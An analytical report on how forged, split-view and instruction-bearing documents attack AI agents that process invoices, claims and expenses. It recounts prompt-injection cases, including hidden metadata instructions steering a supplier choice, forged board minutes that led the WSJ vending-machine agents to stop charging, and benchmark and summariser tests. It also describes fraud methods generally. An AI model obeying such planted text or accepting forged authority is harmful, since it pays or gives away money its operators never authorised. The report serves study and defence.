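# Adversarial documents as an attack surface for autonomous AI agents

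## What happens to a document that an agent reads and no person checks?

An adversarial document is one that someone has made or altered to cause a wrong belief, decision or action in the person or machine that reads it. Forged cheques and false invoices are old examples, and for a long time people read them. Companies, insurers and banks now give some of this reading to AI agents, which are systems that read inputs, decide what to do and do it with tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Handling a document from receipt to final action with no human review is called straight-through processing.

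*The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in July 2026, describes financial firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. A person reviewing a recommendation can still catch a false document before money moves, but when software acts without that review, firms need another way to catch it.

### The $4,800 invoice

In an invented example, a company has bought packaging from the same supplier for six years. An email arrives with a PDF invoice for $4,800, the right amount for the last delivery. The invoice lists new bank details near the bottom of the page.

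Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* lists agents that collect invoices from emails, supplier portals and electronic data feeds (AP is accounts payable, the department that pays a company's bills). The agent in this case finds the message in the payables mailbox and saves the attachment. A clerk might have noticed that the sender's address was one letter off, or that the invoice came on the ninth from a supplier that bills at the end of the month. An agent could notice these things too, but only if its designers had it keep the message and compare it with earlier ones.

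The received file then goes through ingestion, the steps that turn it into the text or images a model reads. Software can copy characters directly out of many PDFs. If the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of the text into machine-readable characters. Some systems instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can read a page directly from its picture. A clerk opens the file and looks at the displayed page, where she might notice that the bank details are in a slightly different typeface or that the logo is blurry. The agent may be working from extracted characters, and the file format doesn't guarantee that they match the displayed page.

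At the interpretation step, the model identifies the supplier's name, the total and the account number. It may also detect that the account differs from the one on file. A clerk can draw on information that isn't on the page. For example, she may remember that the supplier's owner rang last week about a late pallet and didn't mention changing banks.

The decision usually depends on business rules. *The State of ePayables 2025* (Bartolini, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which software schedules an invoice for payment without human intervention if it has a purchase order and satisfies every rule the company has set. Any other invoice goes to a person as an exception. A common test is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The $4,800 invoice passes because the company ordered the packaging, the packaging arrived,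 and the price is right. The match checks whether the company owes the money, but not who owns the bank account listed on the invoice. A careful clerk would check this separately by calling the supplier on the number already in the company's files. This is an out-of-band check, meaning one made through a channel or record that the sender of the document does not control.

Finally, the agent puts the new account into the supplier's record, schedules the payment and emails a confirmation. Companies have traditionally split these jobs between people, so that whoever approves an invoice cannot also change where the money goes. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse those controls into a single identity. A clerk preparing the payment run would have had another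 chance to ask why a six-year-old supplier has a day-old account. Once the money has gone, the chance of getting it back is limited (Bartolini, *AP in 2026*, 2026). Because the altered record remains, the payment for the real supplier's next invoice also goes to the wrong account.

A clerk handling a false invoice has several chances to notice something that nobody told her to look for, while an agent has only the comparisons that someone built into it or that its model happens to make. The clerk might well miss the signs too, since people also pay false invoices.

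The company also can't refuse every change of bank details, because suppliers do change banks. Only 27% of the payables departments in Bartolini's 2026 survey let suppliers update this kind of information through an online portal. At the rest, a genuine change presumably arrives in much the same way as the false one, in a message or document that someone has to process.

### Four kinds of deception

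Suppose the invoice comes from a criminal who has never sold any cardboard boxes. It is then a forged document, one whose visible contents or claimed origin is false. Forgery attacks the decision step. The agent ingests and interprets the document correctly, but the information in it is false, so reading it more accurately would not help.

A split-view document is a file whose displayed page differs in meaning from the text that software extracts from it. The attack targets ingestion, the step in which the agent takes in that text. A manager who opened a split-view invoice would see the supplier's usual account number, while the agent would receive a different one. Asking a person to glance at the page therefore gives little protection.

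Attackers can also alter an image so that a machine misreads text that a person reads correctly, for example by mistaking $4,800 for another amount. The error occurs at ingestion if OCR reads the image, or at interpretation if a vision-language model reads it directly.

The remaining kind is the embedded instruction. In prompt injection, a model follows text in the material it is processing as an instruction. The injection is indirect when that text arrives in outside content, such as a document. It attacks the agent's interpretation of the document. An agent that should treat a whole invoice as information about a bill instead takes part of it as an order, and the harm appears in what the agent then decides and does. SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents* reports an example from the security firm Bowbridge. Someone had asked an agent to review supplier quotes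 and pick the cheapest. One quote carried a hidden instruction in its metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside a file's contents, and the agent recommended that supplier although its quote was the most expensive. Bowbridge named no buyer and gave no date, so the example shows how the attack works but is not evidence of how common it is.

A single file can belong to more than one of these kinds. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park showed ChatGPT extracting and acting on text that Microsoft Word hides from the reader. That file was both a split-view document and a prompt injection. Park's tests date from the time of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so they are evidence that this attack is possible but don't reliably show how current models behave.

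Sorting adversarial documents by step is useful because a defence at one step can leave the others open. For example, software that compares the extracted text with the displayed page would catch a split-view invoice but miss a forged one, in which the two match.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Judging any defence requires an assumption about what the attacker controls. For documents, it is reasonable to assume that the attacker controls the whole file, and usually the message around it, but not the model, the task the company gave the agent, or the company's own records. Those records include the purchase order, the supplier's entry in the accounting system and the history of past payments.

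An attacker sending the $4,800 invoice may have a genuine one to copy. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates or takes over a trusted email account to request or redirect a payment, and the message can come from the supplier's real mailbox. But the attacker still can't change the account number in the buyer's records unless the agent overwrites it.

An adaptive attacker observes a defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. If the company rejects the invoice, the attacker can send a different version next week, which costs almost nothing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, therefore has to be read alongside the number of tries the attacker gets. Suppose a defence lets through 2% of attempts. A criminal who sends one invoice will almost certainly fail. If the criminal sends fifty, and each has an independent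 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better than 64%, while one who keeps resending a file that the defence always blocks will never succeed.

Defences also stop some honest documents. The false positive rate is the share of honest documents that a control wrongly flags. At a company that receives 10,000 invoices a month, five of them adversarial, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 honest invoices. If it also caught four of the five adversarial ones, staff would get about 104 alerts, of which four mattered. They would already be handling exceptions, which averaged 19.9% of invoices in Bartolini's 2026 survey, or 1,990 a month at this company. Staff who learn that nearly every alert is harmless may start approving flagged invoices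 with little scrutiny.

### How much work already runs without review

The best figures are for invoices. Bartolini, of the research firm Ardent Partners, surveyed 194 payables, finance and purchasing leaders between March and May 2026 and found that an average of 38.3% of invoices were processed without human handling. The payments company Bottomline sponsored the study, and more than half the respondents worked at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. The 2025 edition put the average at 35.4%, with 51% at the best-performing fifth of companies and 29% at the others. The rise is weak evidence of a trend, because the share of suppliers billing electronically fell from 57.4% to 45.7% between the same two editions, which looks more like a change in who answered than in how companies work.

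Other surveys found much less automation. International Finance reported on a September 2025 survey by Ottimate, a payables software vendor, in which only 4% of 225 mid-market finance leaders had automated every step from invoice to payment. SSON's *The State of Accounts Payable Market Report 2026* finds most organisations reporting automation levels below 20%. These results conflict less than they seem to. Bartolini's average is a share of invoices, while Ottimate's 4% is a share of companies, and a company can process a third of its invoices without manual work while people still handle the rest. Ottimate's respondents also came from much smaller firms.

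Matching software with fixed rules has done much of this unreviewed work for years, without an AI agent. In the 2026 Ardent survey, 34% of respondents were piloting AI in selected uses and 23% were deploying it across several functions, but only 1% described it as a core operating capability. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports higher use, with 67% of finance teams running AI in accounts payable, though only 39% had built the operating model to do so at scale.

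Automation is also uneven along the pipeline. In Bartolini's 2025 survey, 41% of payables teams had fully automated invoice approvals and 33% had fully automated payment execution, but only 7% had fully automated supplier onboarding, the process that normally puts a supplier's bank details into the records. So people at most companies still have a hand in the most dangerous part of the $4,800 invoice example, at least when a supplier is new. The survey did not cover how many companies let software change an existing supplier's details.

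Insurers let software decide less often. Adacta's *State of Claims Process Automation 2026* reports a late-2025 survey of 110 senior insurance decision-makers in Europe. Just over half automated 10% or less of their claims decisions, and 8% made more than half of them without human review. Adacta sells insurance software and so has an interest in showing insurers how much more they could automate, but evidence from the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, also suggests that insurers are cautious. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were using generative AI, most still at the proof-of-concept stage. In an EIOPA statement (2026), the regulator's chair, Petra Hielkema, described the growth as gradual and "with strong human oversight". Insurers do use these models to process documents, though. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey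 on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the uses insurers reported were internal, including document analysis and data extraction.

In the United States, whether a claim is approved or denied may matter more than the overall rate. Decerto, another vendor, reads guidance from the country's insurance regulators as allowing full automation of approvals while a person reviews denials, reductions and suspicions of fraud. The guidance, as Decerto quotes it, only directs regulators to assess how far humans take part in final decisions, so the rest is the vendor's inference. If insurers do build their systems this way, honest claimants gain some protection against a wrongful refusal, but no person checks the approvals that dishonest claimants seek.

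There are no good figures for lending and customer onboarding. The nearest official evidence is a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that some 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents. It also reports that 46% of firms had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within the coming year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, which would presumably include granting a loan or opening an account. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) describes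 similar caution in corporate finance departments.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". Nearly half the British respondents have an agent that is allowed to act within fixed rules, which is autonomous in one sense.

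The looser sense of "autonomous" is more relevant to adversarial documents. The $4,800 invoice can succeed without a broadly autonomous agent, as long as the agent follows its rules and those rules don't require it to check the bank account. Nobody knows how many documents agents now read and act on with no person involved, because the invoice surveys include plain matching software and the surveys of agents count firms, not documents.

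## How does document fraud work, and what has generative AI changed?

In most document fraud, the person who wants the money also supplies the evidence for it. The employee brings the receipt, the borrower brings the payslip and the supplier sends the invoice. Organisations accept this because gathering the evidence themselves would cost too much and because most people are honest. Generative AI, software that produces new text and images on request, has made false evidence much easier to make. This helps criminals most when making the evidence was the hardest part of the fraud.

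### The established patterns

The simplest pattern is a bill for something the company never bought. It works because a large company has thousands of suppliers and nobody in the payables department can remember every purchase. The three-way match stops such a bill if the company insists on a purchase order, so the fraud works best on spending that often has no purchase order, such as subscriptions, repairs and professional fees. An employee can also commit this fraud by adding an invented supplier to the company's records. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* calls this a "ghost vendor" and warns that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can create a long paper trail for it.

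The $4,800 invoice, which bills a real debt but lists a false bank account, is what British banks call invoice and mandate fraud. It works because the company lets an incoming message change the company's records.

Business email compromise makes both frauds more persuasive. When a criminal replies within a real conversation from a supplier's account, the recipient assumes the supplier wrote the message. A criminal who only uses the chief executive's name relies on junior staff not to question the boss. Home buyers are also good targets because they send one very large payment to people they barely know. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes buyers who wired more than $449,000 in August 2025 after an email impersonating their lawyers. Luckily, the whole sum was still in the receiving account when the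 FBI asked the bank to freeze it.

Expense fraud doesn't require impersonation. An employee can raise the total on a genuine receipt, claim the same receipt twice or invent a purchase. *Telltale signs of expenses fraud* (2026), from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, also lists claims filed under the names of employees who don't exist. Employers treat a receipt as proof that someone spent money on the company's behalf, but it often doesn't name the buyer, and the person who submits it is the one claiming the money.

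A bank or lender has more difficulty checking a new customer's documents, because it has no history to compare them with. A loan applicant can submit a false payslip along with a false bank statement that appears to confirm it. In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), the lawyer Arun Chauhan says fraudsters already use generative AI to make payslips, tax forms and bank statements. FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports the FBI's warning that they also use it to make identity documents.

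Insurers have to judge events after they have happened. A claimant can edit a photograph to add a dent to a car, or raise the figure on a repair bill, and the insurer must either accept the evidence or send someone to inspect the car. For a small claim, the inspection may cost more than the amount claimed.

In the last pattern, the document may be genuine. A business can borrow against its unpaid invoices. If a lender advances 80% of a $100,000 invoice, the business gets $80,000 now and the lender recovers it when the customer pays. A dishonest business pledges the same invoice to three lenders and collects $240,000 against the $100,000 the customer owes. Each lender sees a true invoice for real goods, but the business lies when it promises that nobody else has a claim on it. A lender can't detect the lie from the invoice, because the evidence is in the other lenders' records.

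### The official losses

Business email compromise cost the people and companies who complained to the FBI $3.05 billion in 2025, up 10% from $2.77 billion the year before. Only investment fraud cost more. The average loss across the 24,768 complaints was about $123,000. These figures include some frauds that used only an email or a phone call, not a document, and exclude victims who didn't complain. They also don't cover some of the patterns above, because the FBI has no category for doctored insurance claims or invoices pledged twice.

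The 2025 report was also the first to count complaints that mention AI. Among the business email compromise complaints, 135 did, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. The true figures are probably much higher, because a complaint is counted only if it mentions AI, and a payables clerk who receives a fluent email can't tell what wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams similarly don't realise how far AI was involved.

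In Britain, by contrast, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, reports that losses from invoice and mandate scams and from chief executive impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, though comparable figures go back only to 2020. It puts all payment fraud at £1.28 billion, up 4%. Today's Conveyancer's *Redirected invoice scams down, but fraud remains ‘a national security threat’* puts invoice and mandate losses at £41.3 million. Payment Expert (2026) adds that scams which redirect a payment, including those in which criminals pose as the police or a bank, now make up less than a quarter of losses from payments that victims make themselves, down from more than half in 2020.

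British losses to false invoices fell in 2025, even though anyone could make a convincing invoice in a minute, so easier forgery doesn't automatically lead to more stolen money. UK Finance credits the banks' spending on prevention and their efforts to educate customers, but as a banking trade body it has an interest in saying so. Its figures count only frauds in which someone lost money, so criminals may have sent more false invoices than ever and had less success with them.

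### A million emails in three days

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected a campaign of more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States, that tried to get payables departments to make a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Each email appeared to come from the chief executive or another senior executive of the recipient's company, approving an invoice that was included further down the email. The invoice was a detailed bill for an annual subscription, with the logos of ServiceNow, which sells workplace software to large organisations. Beneath it were two "forwarded" emails in which the executive and ServiceNow's president seemed to discuss the purchase. The criminals had invented all of it, and Microsoft found no evidence that they had broken into ServiceNow or any other company they impersonated.

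Each part of the message addresses a doubt a clerk might have. The invoice shows what the money is for, the conversation explains why nobody in payables had heard of the purchase, and the chief executive's approval makes up for the missing purchase order. But all three came from the same sender, so their agreement doesn't show that the invoice is genuine. An agent built to look for an invoice, a business reason and an approval would have found all of them in this one email, although Microsoft describes the targets as people and does not suggest that the criminals had software in mind.

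The emails contained mistakes. At least one subject line misspelled "payment", the forwarded emails lacked the technical details that real ones carry, and the name on the message didn't match the email address. Microsoft did not report how many companies, if any, paid.

Microsoft did find signs of AI. The code that laid out the emails was full of long explanatory comments and tidy section labels, which are more typical of language models than of people in a hurry. Microsoft says these signs don't establish how much of the campaign AI produced. Mail-merge software could have produced the variation between emails twenty years ago, since the company and executive names changed from target to target but the invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same.

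Eaton, of the email security firm Sublime, examined messages that almost certainly came from the same operation, since they used the same false ServiceNow domain and one of the same sending addresses. Between the invented emails, he found labels that looked like leftovers from instructions to an AI model. His examples also had an invoice and a W-9 attached. A W-9 is the form on which an American supplier gives its customers its name, address and taxpayer number, and this one was only meant to make the invoice more believable.

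A PDF can retain earlier versions of itself. In this one, Eaton found a scan of a blank form that someone had filled in for a company called Scaled Solutions USA, before changing the details to ServiceNow's. He then found other frauds with W-9s that named different suppliers but retained the same blank scan and Scaled Solutions details in their earlier versions. AI had probably written the correspondence, but the criminals were still reusing one old form, which left him a record of their earlier frauds.

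The details on the ServiceNow form were all public. An agent that checked them against a public register would presumably have found that they matched, and might have trusted the invoice more. But no public register would have shown whether the bank account on the invoice belonged to ServiceNow.

### Small receipts and automatic approval

The clearest evidence that AI has changed document fraud comes from expense claims, which involve much smaller sums. None of the fake receipts flagged by AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, were AI-made in March 2025, but 70.8% were by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total. ICAEW, citing the Financial Times, gives AppZen's figure for September 2025 as about 14%, so most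 of the rise came in the following eight months.

The 70.8% is a share of the fakes that AppZen caught, not of all receipts. Its technology chief, Kunal Verma, says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of what employees submit. The share could have risen because more people were cheating, because the same people had switched to AI, or because AppZen had become better at recognising AI images. But the rise from none to seven in ten is so large that a real switch to AI seems very likely. It is much less clear whether total expense fraud has grown.

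The AI-made receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives a median of around $32, so a few large claims pull the average up. One person accounted for $12,900, nearly 9% of the total.

Small claims suit automatic approval because checking them can cost more than the fraud does. Suppose a company gets 10,000 expense claims a month, of which 20 are fakes worth $100 each. The fakes cost it $2,000. If someone on $36 an hour spent five minutes on every claim, the checking would cost $30,000. The company therefore sets a limit and lets software pay any claim below it that breaks no rule. AppZen's own product works in a similar way. According to the investment research firm Sacra, it gives each claim a risk score, approves the low-risk ones automatically and sends only the exceptions to a person. ICAEW's Ian Pay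 says a company is only really in trouble if it has "a culture of waving through claims", but a company that sets an automatic approval limit has made this its policy for small claims.

The limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims. One employee in AppZen's data submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50, about $2,200 in total. Any one of them would have looked like an ordinary lunch expense. The pattern shows only when someone adds them up, and a criminal lawyer told ICAEW that the problem is with the trend rather than the receipt.

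Verma believes that employees choose these amounts to stay under the limits, and some surely do. But most honest expenses are small too, and an employee inventing a plausible purchase will naturally choose a taxi or a sandwich. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* also acknowledges that some people are only replacing a genuine receipt they have lost.

A survey by Emburse, which also sells expense software, suggests far more cheating. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of 2,000 American and British workers admitted using AI to make a fake receipt (40% in the United States and 29% in Britain). Of those who had, 36% used AI tools their employer paid for. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) breaks down the American answers: 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had raised the price of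 a real one and 6% had replaced a lost receipt.

This is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count, which averages about four employees at each company where it found any AI fakes. If a third of staff were doing it, a company with 3,000 employees would have 1,000 of them. AppZen's software surely misses some, and its data cover claims at particular companies while the survey asked people whether they had ever done it, but those differences don't seem nearly big enough to explain the gap. The survey was online, and Emburse has described what the 19% did in two different ways, once as inventing purchases and once as claiming more than they had spent. Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026), from another seller of expense software, covered 8,000 workers and found 8% using AI to fake receipts. All of these firms gain when finance directors worry about fake receipts. The survey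 figures are better evidence that the practice is no longer rare than of how common it is.

### What AI has made cheaper

People could buy fake receipts long before AI could generate them. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, Schneier remembers a British company that advertised them to people covering up affairs, when making one required special paper and printers. Later, it took a computer and some artistic skill. Websites that filled in a template then became the usual method until AI overtook them, according to Gaetano (2026) in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*. These sites had already removed much of the need for skill, and AI then removed the fee and the need to visit a dubious website. PYMNTS says a free image generator can now produce a realistic receipt in under a minute.

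Variety may matter more in the long run. Every customer of a template site gets much the same receipt, so software that has processed one has a good chance of recognising the next. An image generator can make each receipt different, including the creases and coffee stains. Whether software can still recognise a false document from the document alone is a separate question. Supporting papers can be varied in the same way. To make a ghost vendor convincing, someone used to have to write consistent letters, quotes and delivery notes covering several years. Now each extra document takes almost no effort, so a thick file is no longer much evidence that a supplier exists.

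Generative AI has improved the writing in mass fraud emails more than it has increased their volume. Each message in a large mailing can now be as well written as one that a criminal spent an afternoon on. But spammers were sending messages by the million well before generative AI, and the criminals who sent the million emails did so through accounts at several commercial email services.

### What a fraud still needs

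However convincing the invoice is, the money has to go to an account that the criminal can empty. Criminals often use money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts, sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Banks and their partners disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to data collected by UK Finance. The accounts are scarce enough that criminals reuse them, which can undo a fraud. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank queried the payment because of the earlier freeze, and the sending bank was able to recall it.

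In 2025, the FBI froze 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases where it used its rapid freezing process. Victims in general can expect a worse result, because the process depends on someone reporting the theft quickly. If an agent pays a false invoice and files it as settled, people may have no reason to report the theft until the real supplier complains.

The criminal also needs a plausible pretext. A ServiceNow bill is plausible at a company large enough to use ServiceNow, but not at a bakery. AI can help research a target and write the pretext, but it can't put a purchase order into the buyer's system or make the supplier confirm a new bank account over the phone.

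These two needs probably explain why AI has shown up much more clearly in expense claims than in the figures for invoice fraud. An employee making a false claim already meets both, because the employer pays into the employee's own bank account and work travel provides the pretext. The employee lacked only a receipt, which AI now produces for free. A criminal who wants to redirect a supplier's payment could always type an invoice, and still has to meet both needs.

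If that is right, loans and insurance should be more exposed than supplier payments, because a dishonest borrower or claimant also asks for money under their own name and for an ordinary reason. Neither the FBI nor UK Finance publishes the figures needed to test this.

Forged identity papers could also weaken the limit on payee accounts by making it easier to open one in a false name. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-prevention firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals already use deepfakes and invented identities when opening accounts. British loss figures don't show the effect yet. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports that losses from ID fraud fell 12% in 2025, to £54 million. But that figure may not include accounts that criminals open in false names to receive stolen money, because the loss falls on whoever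 paid the invoice.

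## Can a false document be recognised from the document alone?

An invoice is false because of facts outside it, such as the supplier never having sent it or the bank account belonging to someone else. A reader who has only the file must look for indirect signs of forgery, such as an odd story, inconsistent numbers or traces of editing. Careless forgers leave many of these signs. Taking more care reduces their number, and software now does much of that work for the forger.

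### The vending machine's board of directors

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed the experiment to see what an agent would do with money, autonomy and human colleagues, and the startup Andon Labs built the system. The agent, Claudius, was instructed to make a profit by ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack, a workplace chat app. The Journal published Joanna Stern's account on 18 December, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, and the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried it.

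The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the journalists defeated it without documents. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free-for-all. Her colleague Rob Barry cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

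Anthropic replaced Claudius with a version running on a better model, Sonnet 4.5, and added an agent called Seymour Cash to supervise it. For a while this worked, and Claudius turned down requests for discounts and special orders.

Long then returned with a PDF that appeared to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and that its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She also gave Claudius forged board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After an agitated discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decisions, and everything was free again.

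The incorporation paper and the minutes supported each other, but both came from a customer who wanted free snacks. Stern thought the minutes were obviously AI-generated, but more convincing ones would have had the same flaw. Seymour also assessed the evidence, but received it through Claudius and had no other source to check it against. The minutes also removed the authority of the agent that should have rejected them.

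Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius's context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that this model had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic gives its users. Nobody tested whether Long's claims would have worked without any documents, so it is unclear how much the PDF contributed. Nearly 70 journalists were trying to break the system, and Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, so the case shows that two agents can accept forged authority but not how often today's agents would.

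### A helpful note about bank accounts

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models under more controlled conditions. In each of its 155 cases, an agent does a legitimate task, but some of the files it consults contain false guidance. In one case, the agent receives invoices, a list of suppliers and a list of purchase orders, and has to report the suspicious invoices. Some of the invoices list a bank account that doesn't match the supplier's record, as the $4,800 invoice did.

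The researchers added a note that posed as guidance from the accounts department. It explained away the mismatched account numbers on four invoice pages as leftovers from a change of bank that someone had already reviewed. If the attack works, the agent produces a normal-looking fraud report that leaves out at least one of those invoices. The agent has the correct account numbers throughout, so it can resist the attack by giving the supplier's record more weight than the note's plausible excuse, without any skill at spotting forgeries.

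Jin and colleagues give no success rate for this case alone. It belongs to a group of 25 cases about misplaced trust in context. Attacks in this group succeeded 58.7% of the time on average across nine combinations of model and agent software, the highest rate of the benchmark's six groups. Rates ranged from 32% for Claude Code running Opus 4.6 to 84% for Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the 25 cases repeated a false claim in several places so that the sources seemed to agree, and those attacks succeeded in 31 of 45 attempts. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the fake ServiceNow emails also relied on this kind of false agreement.

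These rates don't measure how often a false invoice alone would fool a payables agent, because the researchers also changed the agent's "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a type of task, to tell the agent to consult the note. A stranger who emails an invoice can't normally make that change, but an employee or someone who tampers with a downloaded skill might be able to.

### The email that was never sent

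But a sender can put a false explanation inside the message itself. In *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, Ahmed (2026) reports a test that the security firm Forcepoint published on 28 September 2026. Ben Gibney and his colleagues gave an AI email summariser messages about a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. Inside each message they placed what looked like a later email in the same thread, with the date changed to 3 September and the invoice raised to €46,200.

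The researchers tested six versions of the false email, ten times each. The email was in plain view, below 30 blank lines or hidden, each with and without an explicit instruction to the AI. All 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, including the ten from the version in plain view with no instruction. The most detailed description of the versions is in Japanese, in 三村 (2026), *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*.

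Adding an instruction did make the attack worse, because in all three versions that had one, the summary left out the four true facts the researchers were tracking. But a scan for hidden text would have found nothing in the plain version of the September email. A company might have thought such a scan was enough after Forcepoint's previous test, which relied on hidden text and which Gibney describes in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*.

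Ahmed calls the technique indirect prompt injection, but the versions without an instruction look more like ordinary forgery. The summariser found two figures for the same invoice and reported the one that seemed more recent, as a person in a hurry might.

The 60 out of 60 result is also less conclusive than it sounds. Forcepoint used one email client, made-up data and a summariser with no guardrails. It set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes the answers nearly identical every time, so ten runs of one email are closer to one observation than to ten. It published no September results for other models and didn't claim that criminals were using the technique on summarisers. Criminals already use invented threads to deceive people, as in the ServiceNow campaign. The lawyer Arun Chauhan says in ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) that someone can use AI to produce,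 within ten minutes, an email thread agreeing a price.

### What experienced people notice

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors could recognise altered documents. They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers belonging to one of the researchers. AI coding agents then replaced his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants. The resulting 134 PDFs kept the original fonts, layouts and amounts of money.

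Each freelancer reviewed one applicant's papers in the usual way, without knowing that anyone had altered them. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) mentioned a real sign of the forgery. All 14 were about numbers that didn't match, such as an account number with different last digits in two parts of the same statement. Editing had introduced these errors by accident, and the researchers had left them in.

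The reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 that contained no contradiction.

Their visual suspicions did not help. They thought that transactions in seven savings statements looked cropped or edited, or that the backgrounds were inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading. They might well have been suspicious of the originals too if they had received them.

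The study's three reviewers, paid $25 or $30 each, are too few to represent a profession, and a lender would normally do more than read the papers. The study included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure how often the reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. Scam.ai, the company behind it, also has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, the files contained mistakes that a reader could find, and the reviewers missed most of them.

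Software should do better than people at this job, because a computer can easily do tedious checks such as comparing account numbers across 45 files. Ren and colleagues found contradictions in 101 of the 132 files when they checked, though they had the originals to guide them. But a forger can run the same comparison before sending the file. A consistency check catches forgers who didn't bother, who may be a large share of them, but it would find nothing wrong in a file like the 31 consistent ones.

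### What a detector looks for

A phone usually stores the time, the place and its own model in each photograph's metadata, which a reader doesn't normally see. ICAEW suggests comparing these details with the claim. For example, a lunch receipt photographed in a different city from the lunch is worth querying. Missing metadata is much weaker evidence of forgery, since many apps remove it when someone sends a picture. A forger can also edit metadata. ICAEW also suggests looking closely at creases and shadows, which AI tends to make slightly wrong or slightly too perfect.

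Editing can leave traces in the image. JPEG compresses a picture in small square blocks and discards some fine detail in each. If someone alters the total on a scanned invoice and saves it again, the new digits may have a different compression history from the pixels around them. Their edges, typeface or background grain may also differ slightly. Specialised detectors learn these patterns and score each pixel by how likely it is to have been changed.

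Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, tested 14 detectors on eight collections of altered documents, using each one exactly as its developers had released it. None worked reliably across the different types of document. (Ren is the corresponding author of this benchmark as well, so it isn't fully independent of the loan study.)

Many of the detectors ranked pixels fairly well. Given one altered and one genuine pixel, they gave the altered one the higher score at least 76% of the time. But a detector also needs a cut-off score above which it flags a pixel as altered, and the standard cut-off was badly wrong for documents. With that cut-off, these detectors correctly identified almost none of the altered areas. In collections of doctored photographs, the altered area usually covers 10% to 30% of the picture. In the document collections it averaged between 0.27% and 4.17%, because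 changing a single digit can turn $4,800 into $9,800.

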